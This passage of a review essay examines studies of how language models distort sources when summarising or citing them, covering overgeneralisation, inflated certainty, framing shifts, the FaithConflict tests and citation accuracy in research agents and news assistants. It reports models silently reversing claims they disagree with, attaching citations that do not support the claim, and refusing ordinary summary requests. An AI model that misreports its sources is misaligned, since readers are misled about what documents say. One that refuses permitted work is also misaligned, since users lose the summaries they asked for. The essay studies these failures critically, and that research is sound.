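They also recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalised twice as often as the abstracts and almost exactly as often as ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six models they say did differ. The p-values, which measure how surprising a gap would be if there were no real difference, were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. The usual cutoff of 0.05 falls between them, but neither meets the stricter 0.025 that the paper's methods section sets for this analysis.

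Asking for accuracy made the summaries less accurate overall, raising the odds of a generalised summary to 1.9 times those with the plain request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied by model, from a near doubling for DeepSeek to a drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this, and they tried only one wording of the request. A third prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, had no significant effect.

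The study also compared summaries of full articles by three systems (GPT-4 Turbo in two versions, ChatGPT-4o, and DeepSeek) with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries didn't generalise significantly more than the articles. The models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported this as "nearly five times as likely", which most readers will take to mean five times the rate. Odds are the number of generalised summaries divided by the number of restricted ones, and they grow faster than the rate. If 30% of the experts' summaries generalised, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the rate. The 4.85 figure also combines models with very different results.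 The regression results imply odds about twice the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo through its developer interface and about 29 times the experts' for DeepSeek.

### Whether broader wording misleads

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the models used broader wording but doubts that this amounts to exaggeration. He argues that abstracts are short and cautious, while the discussion sections of the same papers often generalise much further. Readers expect a summary to interpret, so a summary can be coded as an overgeneralisation even if it says what a sensible reader would have inferred.

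The examples in the paper partly support his view. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of obesity-associated cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison with no surgery but wrote "is associated", and the paper counted that as an overgeneralisation. Few readers would be misled by the change. Another study looked at young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. It concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, improved blood-sugar control more than placebo did through 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. That summary omits the doses, the duration, the comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim of safety. The paper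 counts both summaries as overgeneralisations, so its percentages show how often models chose broader wording. The share of summaries that would mislead a reader is unknown and presumably smaller.

Grawitch's complaint about abstracts is weaker for medicine. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a summary that goes beyond a medical abstract has probably gone beyond the discussion too. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with full articles and found a larger gap, with odds 6.7 times those of the articles.

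In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought that these generics applied to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. A patient might therefore expect a treatment that "reduces falls" to work for them, when a scientist would read the phrase as shorthand for a result in one sample.

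Grawitch also tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the source. The models didn't reliably produce the generalisations. He calls the test anecdotal, and a test on one article can't show whether newer models have improved.

### Certainty in newer models

The best evidence on newer models concerns a related kind of overstatement. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models preserve the certainty of a claim when they reword it. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the unlabeled original and reworded versions twice, once in each order, and chose the one that stated the finding with more certainty. Its choices matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did, though people agreed with each other only weakly (an alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

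Belem and colleagues had five models, most of them small, summarise or reword 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they kept, and increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. In radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5%. The figures exclude omitted claims, so they measure overstatement separately from omission. Belem and colleagues have checked their single-sentence results against human judgements, but not yet these whole-document results.

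Larger models, which the researchers tested only on single sentences, did somewhat better or about the same. When asked to report a scientific finding in the style of *The New York Times*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the finding's certainty in 75% of cases and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 56%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family, but weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Overstatement is common but not universal, so correcting for it in every model could make some weaken claims too much.

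Asking for accuracy did help in these tests. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the share of news-style rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42%, averaged across models. Peters and Chin-Yee used different models, a different task and a different measure, so both results can be right. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

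### Changes of framing

A summary can also change how positive or negative its source seems. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases. The lowest and highest rates were both for reviews, at 14.5% for Llama 3 8B and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. All four models are old, and three are small enough to run on a personal computer, so current models may do better.

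Most of these changes were modest. Positive reviews became neutral, and interviews shifted between neutral and negative. No model switched between positive and negative in more than 2.2% of cases. Labelling errors could account for some of the changes. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 5% of texts, independently for sources and summaries, nearly 10% of faithful summaries would seem to have changed framing.

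Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries give too much weight to the start of a document. They split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was in meaning to each part. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle by more than a set margin. This effect is small and may not be a fault, since news interviews and reviews often begin with the main point. The researchers didn't check whether good human summaries favour the opening as much.

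### Why summaries overstate

Chin-Yee suggests in the Utrecht announcement that models learn from their training text to overgeneralise, since scientists often draw broad conclusions from narrow samples. Some of Belem and colleagues' results fit this. Two models changed certainty much more often when writing in a newspaper style than when paraphrasing, and adopted phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered". Models distorted radiology reports less, and radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt. But imitation can't easily explain why models overstate more than people do. Journalists writing about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, while the models changed it in 44% to 75%. This comparison is rough, because the journalists may have had more information and different aims. None of these studies tested whether training models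 on more cautious text changes their summaries.

The second explanation is that people prefer confident prose. Developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers, and raters may favour answers that sound helpful and widely applicable over careful ones. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models began to prefer emphatic language after this kind of training. That work tested question answering, so it doesn't show whether the training also makes summaries overstate. In the study by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics as broader and more credible than even laypeople did. This suggests that models associate such wording with stronger evidence, though the study doesn't show how they learned the association.

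Alessa and colleagues found that models give extra weight to the start of a document. This could explain some omissions, because articles often put their limitations near the end, but they didn't test whether it causes models to drop qualifiers.

Researchers have tested other possible causes more directly, including randomness in how models choose words, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of overgeneralising were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that the least random setting increased distortion of certainty in every model, mostly by strengthening claims. Randomness therefore can't be the main cause of added certainty, and lowering the temperature doesn't reliably prevent distortion. Models might also add certainty by cutting hedges to shorten sentences, but differences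 in length didn't fully explain the effect.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with. They asked each model how much it agreed with a scientific finding, compared the answer with how the model had changed the finding's certainty, and found no meaningful correlation.

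## Alteration of sources that contradict what the model believes

Belem and colleagues found no link between whether a model agreed with a finding and whether it distorted it, but they used findings from real research, few of which a model would flatly reject. Agreement matters much more when a source contradicts what the model learned in training.

When a source contradicts what a model believes, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from contradictions between sources and from inconsistencies in what the model has learned. A model's "belief" here means what it asserts when it has no document to consult. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it for every rewording of the question and rejects the alternative.

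A model summarising a source should report its content accurately even when it contradicts what the model believes. Someone who asks for a summary may want to refute the document, moderate it or decide whether its author is reliable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical note, which should include the patient's reported symptoms even if they conflict with medical knowledge. The model may also be wrong. Some facts change over time, a problem that *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) examines, and people often supply a document because it is newer than the model's training data.

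### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

Zahraei and colleagues built a dataset called FaithConflict to measure how a model's disagreement with a source affects its summaries. It contains 940 pairs of short documents, and each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. In one pair, the documents are identical except that the first concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which is standard medical advice, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs, which is dangerous.

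The researchers asked 22 models for a one-sentence summary of every document. Some of the 22 are versions of one model from different stages of its training. A judge model then labelled each summary as faithful or unfaithful, and it matched the majority of five human annotators on all 100 outputs that they checked. The main measure is a difference between two rates:

> faithfulness gap = share of agreeable sources summarised faithfully − share of disagreeable sources summarised faithfully

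| Model | Agreeable sources | Disagreeable sources | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| Tulu-3 8B, early version without safety data | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 |

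Every model scored lower on sources that contradicted its beliefs than on sources that agreed with them, and even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Every model scored at least 94.5% on the sources that agreed with its beliefs, so a test that uses only uncontroversial documents would miss the problem.

The gap averaged 30.7 points for the 386 safety documents, which contain health and science misinformation or stereotypes about social groups, and 16.8 points for documents about plain facts and mathematics. Mathematical errors aren't offensive, so the mathematics results suggest that disbelief alone can cause alterations. For stereotypes, the disagreeable claims are offensive as well as false, so the test can't separate the effect of offensiveness from that of disbelief.

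On contested political, moral and scientific questions, the average gap was close to zero. Zahraei and colleagues attribute this to models having no firm view on such questions. That explanation is doubtful for some of the documents, such as one that calls the Armenian genocide a disputed claim exaggerated for political purposes. If models firmly reject that description and still report it, a firm belief isn't always enough to make them alter a source.

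### From hedging to silent reversal

The judge model sorted the outputs into eight kinds. The examples below are invented, and all describe the document that recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs.

| Output | Example | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain report | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Faithful |
| Separate disclaimer | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] | Faithful |
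| Hedging | A large study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Unfaithful |
| Editorial label | A large study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Unfaithful |
| Appended correction | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they are safer on their backs. | Unfaithful |
| Reframing | This text describes a hypothetical study of infant sleep. | Unfaithful |
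| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | Unfaithful |
| Silent reversal | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | Unfaithful |

Silent reversal is the most harmful alteration for a reader who wants to know what the source says. GPT-4o summarized a document whose study concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, but its summary said that the researchers had found "no empirical evidence" for the claim. A reader would correctly believe that mental illness doesn't make people inherently dangerous but would be wrong about what the document says, and might cite a bogus study as good evidence against the prejudice it promotes.

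The gap counts all six unfaithful outputs equally, although a reader can see a refusal but not a reversal. That difference changes how the models compare. The next table shows what three of them did with the disagreeable safety documents.

| Model | Faithful | Refused | Silently reversed | Other changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 46.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 23.8% |
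| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 36.3% | 0% | 46.9% | 16.8% |

Claude and Tulu-3 70B have almost the same overall gap (32.3 and 31.2 points), but Claude mostly declined the task, while Tulu-3 often reversed the document's claims. Claude also appended a correction to 23.4% of the disagreeable documents on facts and mathematics. Counting refusals and appended corrections as acceptable would shrink Claude's overall gap to about 7 points, but Tulu-3's only to about 29.5 and GPT-4o's only from 20.5 to about 19.

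A refusal is still a failure, because the user doesn't get the summary they asked for, but it isn't a silent change, which is what Zahraei and colleagues say they are measuring. Their conclusion that better models are less faithful therefore needs qualifying. The larger model did have the larger gap in most of the families they tested, including Llama-3.1. But Claude is at the top of the table mainly because of outputs that don't mislead anyone about the source.

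Among the safety documents, Claude was faithful to 87.5% of those containing health or science misinformation, compared with 64.4% for GPT-4o, but to only 25.2% of those containing stereotypes. Its gap comes more from avoiding repeating prejudice than from rejecting false medical claims.

The rule for hedging is also strict. The judge's instructions count "claims", "the passage states" and "according to the document" as hedges if the document presents its claim as confirmed. Yet Rashkin and colleagues use "according to the document" to test whether a source supports a sentence, and the phrase can be a neutral way to report what a source says. The instructions are also inconsistent, since their example of an acceptable disclaimer begins "The study claims".

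Even so, a reader who noticed the pattern in GPT-4o's hedges could tell what it believed, because it hedged on 11.7% of the safety documents it disagreed with and none of those it agreed with. The gap also doesn't depend on word choice. When the models instead had to choose whether a document supported the claim it stated, contradicted it, or did neither, the average gap on safety documents was 33.0 points across the 19 models with downloadable weights.

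Reversals may be much rarer outside the laboratory. Zahraei and colleagues also asked seven models to summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. The judge labelled 37% to 46% of the summaries unfaithful, depending on the model, but most of these hedged the post's claim. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those in which the model reasoned first, reversed it. The real posts had no matched versions that the models would agree with, so some of the hedging may reflect the posts' informal style rather than disagreement. Writing "the post claims" is also a reasonable way to describe an anonymous post.

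### The effect of preference training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 publish versions of their models from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the gap appears. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. The second stage is preference training, here using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model sees pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The last stage rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

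| Model | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled the gap in every case, and the last training stage changed it little. Preference training also changed the kind of failure. On the safety documents, Tulu-3 70B's rate of silent reversal rose from 6.2% before preference training to 46.9% after it, while its rate of hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because the 70B model had a smaller gap than the 8B model before preference training.

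Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs mark faithful summaries of harmful sources as the worse answer, and that models then generalise this preference. To test the role of safety training, they trained their own 8B models with and without examples containing warnings, refusals or similar behaviour. Removing those examples reduced the gap after preference training from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety documents, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. Safety examples therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

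A general preference for true statements may partly explain these alterations. The researchers scored pairs of ready-made answers with a reward model, a program trained on human or AI preferences to rate answers. For plain factual errors such as "The Sun orbits the Earth", the reward model scored the faithful answer higher in only 23% of pairs. This fits a model learning that false sentences score poorly even when they are attributed to someone else. But the reward model usually scored the faithful answer higher when the error was mathematical, and a second test, using model-written answers about safety documents, found no significant preference either way.

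The researchers repeated preference training on Tulu-3 8B with faithful summaries of disagreeable sources marked as better, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is the best evidence that the preference pairs matter. The researchers didn't measure whether the model became less safe in other ways.

### Reasoning before the summary

In a further test, the researchers told the models to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. They conclude that this makes the problem worse. The gap grew for 17 of the 22 models, often by only a point or so, though for Llama-3.1 70B it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It shrank for the other five, including the preference-trained 70B Tulu-3 model. On the real social media posts, step-by-step reasoning helped every model, and the average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5%.

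Claude's results changed the most with reasoning. It faithfully summarised only 10.3% of the disagreeable documents and 42.4% of the agreeable ones, but the gap between the two stayed the same. Its summaries often called the documents fabricated or noted that they described a huge study without giving any data. The documents were fabricated, from templates with a slot for the claim, so much of what the judge counted as unfaithful was a correct suspicion that reasoning gave Claude the chance to form. The user still didn't get the summary they asked for, and Claude might have treated a real but badly written study the same way.

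### Newer models and ordinary facts

Most of the tested models are old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the newest commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in February 2026. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on other versions of the task, such as answering a question about the document, but got empty or unusable outputs.

Two other studies test newer models on simpler tasks than summarising. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 trivia questions on neutral subjects, each preceded by one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. All three did so at least 97% of the time even for well-known facts.

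The models resisted the false sentence more when they had answered the question before seeing it. In that case, Claude adopted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and the rates were only about 71% for well-known facts. An agent that drafts an answer before it searches is in a similar position. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time.

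Sun and colleagues found that such an instruction doesn't always work. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to ignore its own beliefs and answer multiple-choice questions using only a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted those beliefs in an implausible way, for example by saying that a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The model's ability to copy the relevant sentence barely changed. This may explain why Jeripity Venkata's results differ, because repeating a name from a single sentence is close to copying, while most descriptions require a model to restate or interpret what it read.

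Older studies also disagreed about how often models accept text that contradicts what they believe, perhaps partly because the quality of the false text varied. According to Jeripity Venkata, a 2021 experiment swapped names in real passages but left details that still fitted the original person, and the models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. A later experiment used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted that answer about 96% of the time. Models may therefore summarize a well-written falsehood in a real source more faithfully than a clumsy one.

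A model that checks summaries can also be biased by its disagreement with the source. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model was asked to answer from a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The model repeated the advice, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 versus 0.90). A judge with this bias would penalise faithful descriptions of false sources and might accept descriptions that silently correct them.

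### Whether to repeat a dangerous falsehood

Reporting the infant sleep document without comment could lead a parent to follow dangerous advice. A one-sentence summary leaves out most of what might make a reader suspicious but keeps the claim that a large study confirmed the advice. People who ask for a summary often want to know about the subject as well as the document, so the model has good reason to warn them that the advice is dangerous.

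This is an argument for adding a warning, not for changing the report. Reversing the claim would give the parent sound advice but credit it to a document that says the opposite, and anyone who later relied on that document would be worse off. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when someone asks what to do, such as whether to drink bleach, but they object to covert changes when someone asks what a source says.

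A separate disclaimer serves both aims, because the reader learns what the document claims and why not to follow it. Like the marked correction to the invented falls trial, the disclaimer leaves the source's claim at full strength and adds a note, in this case that the claim contradicts established medical advice.

Refusal is easier to justify when a document only insults a group of people, since repeating it may serve no purpose. But moderators and researchers need to know what such documents contain, and a report with a disclaimer is more useful to them than a refusal.

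Few of the models used disclaimers often. Google's open model Gemma-3 27B added them to 24.4% of its summaries of disagreeable safety documents, and GPT-4o to 0.5%. Asking for strict faithfulness can discourage disclaimers. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement, most models became more faithful. But the smaller Gemma-3 12B stopped adding disclaimers to the documents containing stereotypes, and its faithfulness on them fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. It might work better to ask for the source's claim first and any disagreement in a separate note, but the researchers didn't test this.

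## Whether a cited source says what it is cited for

When a model summarises a single document, the reader knows where every statement is supposed to come from. An agent that has searched the web has many sources, so it adds citations, usually links, to show which page each statement is based on. A citation can fail because the page does not exist, is about something else, or is on topic but does not support the claim.

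Jeong's audit of biomedical agents includes an example of the second failure. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and cited an identification number from PubMed, an index of medical papers. That identification number belongs to a real ophthalmology study that doesn't mention vaccines, although the efficacy figure is roughly right and the model named the right trial in its text.

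A reader who clicks a citation will notice a missing page at once and an off-topic one, such as an eye study, within seconds. An on-topic page that doesn't support the claim takes much longer to rule out, because the claim could be anywhere in it. Jeong hypothesizes that a real but wrong citation may be more hazardous than an invented one, because a working link inspires trust.

Researchers often measure an answer's citations by their precision and recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. The answer below cites the report of the invented falls trial and an invented leaflet from the drug's maker.

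| Sentence | Cited page | Support in that page | Support in either page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls often injure older people. | None | – | No |
| In a 12-week trial of a new drug, falls dropped 18%. | Trial report | Yes | Yes |
| The drug is a daily tablet. | Trial report | No | Yes (leaflet) |
| The drug costs $40 a month. | Leaflet | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 67%. If all four sentences need a citation, citation recall is 50%. Deleting the link from the third sentence would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%, so an agent can score higher on precision by citing less.

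### Research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports with links. A program extracted each citation with the text it covered and checked whether the cited page loaded. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the text and whether it supported the text's facts, numbers and dates. The questions came from a pool of 130, but the models' success rates at producing a cited report are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

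The next table converts the results for nine of the models into outcomes per 100 citations, on the assumption that every citation that passed one test also passed the easier ones.

| Model | Page did not load | Off topic | On topic, no support | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 33.5 | 58.8 |
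| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 29.7 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9 | 13.4 | 32.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7 | 11.9 | 48.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.2 | 20.2 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 16.1 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 24.4 |

For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, and 39% to 77% of citations led to a page that supported the claim. The most common failure was citing a page that was on topic but did not support the claim. This held for every model except Pixtral Large, an open model that produced a cited report for only 17% of questions. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and worse than the small Haiku 4.5.

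Several choices in the method probably lower the support scores. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Models do often cite once for several sentences, but the rule also covers introductory remarks and the agent's own conclusions. In the example above, the program would check "Falls often injure older people" against the trial report and count a failure. The support test also gives a 0 whether the page contradicts the claim, omits the fact, or leaves the judge uncertain. Because the judge considers one page at a time, a sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both could fail twice.

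The support test may also have failed some claims because the judge saw only part of the page. The paper states no length limit for this test, but the topic judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the same limit applied, claims taken from later in a long page would fail. On the other hand, a claim passes if it is merely "consistent" with the page, which makes passing easier. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge but published no error rates, so readers can't correct the scores for its mistakes.

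The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the scores, because the same rules applied to every model. But the rule about earlier sentences can lower the score of a model that cites once per paragraph more than the score of one that cites a source in every sentence.

Jeong's agents used ten search tools to answer unsolved biomedical research questions. Of their 4,863 citations, only about 35 (0.7%) were to sources that didn't exist. The share was below 0.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 but about 15% for GLM-5.1, and most of GLM-5.1's nonexistent citations were clinical trial registration numbers it had given from memory. The low overall rate may not hold in other fields, since Jeong cites a study of mathematical writing by AI in which about 54% of references were invented.

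Jeong's rates, given earlier, for existing citations that don't support their claims (15.9% by one judge model, 10.6% by another) include both off-topic and on-topic papers. They are much lower than the failure rates Onweller and colleagues found, and one likely reason is that Jeong's judges could also answer "partial". The first judge rated 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting their claims and 46.7% as partly supporting them, though the figure for partial support in Jeong's text is 28.1%. Counting partial support as failure would raise the first judge's rate to 62.6%, or to 44.0% using the figure from the text.

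DeepSeek-V4 wrote most of the citations, so the overall rate is close to its own 13.1%. Qwen3.6's rate was 20.2%, and GLM-5.1's was 56.7% on just 97 citations. Giving the three models equal weight would raise the average to 30.0%.

Both judges read only the title and abstract of each paper, so they could have rejected claims that the body of the paper supports. When Jeong had 149 citations checked against full texts, the rate was 16.1%, which suggests this wasn't a large problem, though the sample is small. A greater concern is that people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and their agreement with the judges was weak to moderate (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51). The judges agreed more closely with each other (0.755), but that could be because they made the same mistakes.

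### More searching and more text per source

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. The table shows the share of citations whose source supports the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
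| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude. But at every setting, at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages, so someone who only clicked on them would not have noticed the decline. GPT-5.4 lost most of its points between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, and fewer than nine from 10 to 100.

The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. The percentages at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude. Even with so few citations, GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be chance. For Claude, the nearly steady decline over seven settings is better evidence than the difference between the first and last settings.

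The size of GPT-5.4's fall is less certain. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, and the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls. If those are calls per question, that score is hard to reconcile with the scores of 17% to 37% at 70 to 150 calls in this experiment.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its context is more likely to confuse what each one contains. But an agent that searches more may also write a longer report, with more specific claims and more uncited sentences before each link. The scoring rules would then lower its score even if it understood each page just as well. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

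Showing a model more of each source seems to increase the share of its cited claims that have support, which is the opposite of the effect of giving it more sources. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model that runs on a laptop 63 research questions and a fixed collection of 1,062 papers. The model saw only the beginning of each paper that the search found. With 400 characters per paper, 45% of its cited claims had support. This rose to 55% with 800 characters, 57% with 1,200 and 58% with 1,500.

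Chaganti then replaced the search results with the papers that human authors had cited on the same questions. Support rose from 37% to 58% as the model saw more text, so at 1,500 characters the human-cited papers did no better than the search results. With the HHEM detector as a second judge, support for the search results also rose with more text, from 44% to 61%.

A 400-character extract holds the title and perhaps the first two sentences of an abstract, while a 1,500-character extract may hold the whole abstract. The improvement could therefore come from including the paper's main result rather than from the extra length itself, and Chaganti acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish the two. The experiment also used a single small model with one random seed. Much longer extracts might not help. In an earlier study that Chaganti cites, replacing selected snippets with full pages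 made citations worse.

Even at 1,500 characters, 54% of the model's sentences had no citation. Given the 58% support rate, only about a quarter of all its sentences had a citation that supported them.

The two studies are compatible. A model's context is limited, so an agent that opens more pages may have to read less of each. If that happened to GPT-5.4, reading fewer pages more fully would help, but neither study tested this trade-off.

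### Assistants and search engines

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. This category includes claims that the cited source doesn't support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity, so the average for the other three was about 18%.

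Many of Gemini's problems were missing links. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited information to one outlet but linked to a different one or to nothing. One answer credited NPR, the American public broadcaster, but none of its 11 links led there. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have followed this request only in how it worded its answers. People who don't name a preferred source might see the problem less often.

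The answers contained all three kinds of citation failure. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT each invented links, some of them to the broadcasters' own sites, which could make readers think a broadcaster had removed an article. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. It also wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited does not describe his rule that way.

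A Georgian broadcaster's site had no information on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but Perplexity concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Perplexity treated a lack of coverage as a denial and attributed to the broadcaster a position it had never taken.

According to DW (2025), the German broadcaster that took part in the study, the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. This reduces bias in the comparison between assistants, but the overall rate of problems also depends on how strict the journalists were. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another, which could reflect differences in language, websites or reviewers' standards. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants may draw readers away from their sites.

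There seems to have been no later round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the 2025 figures.

Google's AI Overviews reach far more people because they appear above ordinary search results without anyone asking for them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the pages its overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

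| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
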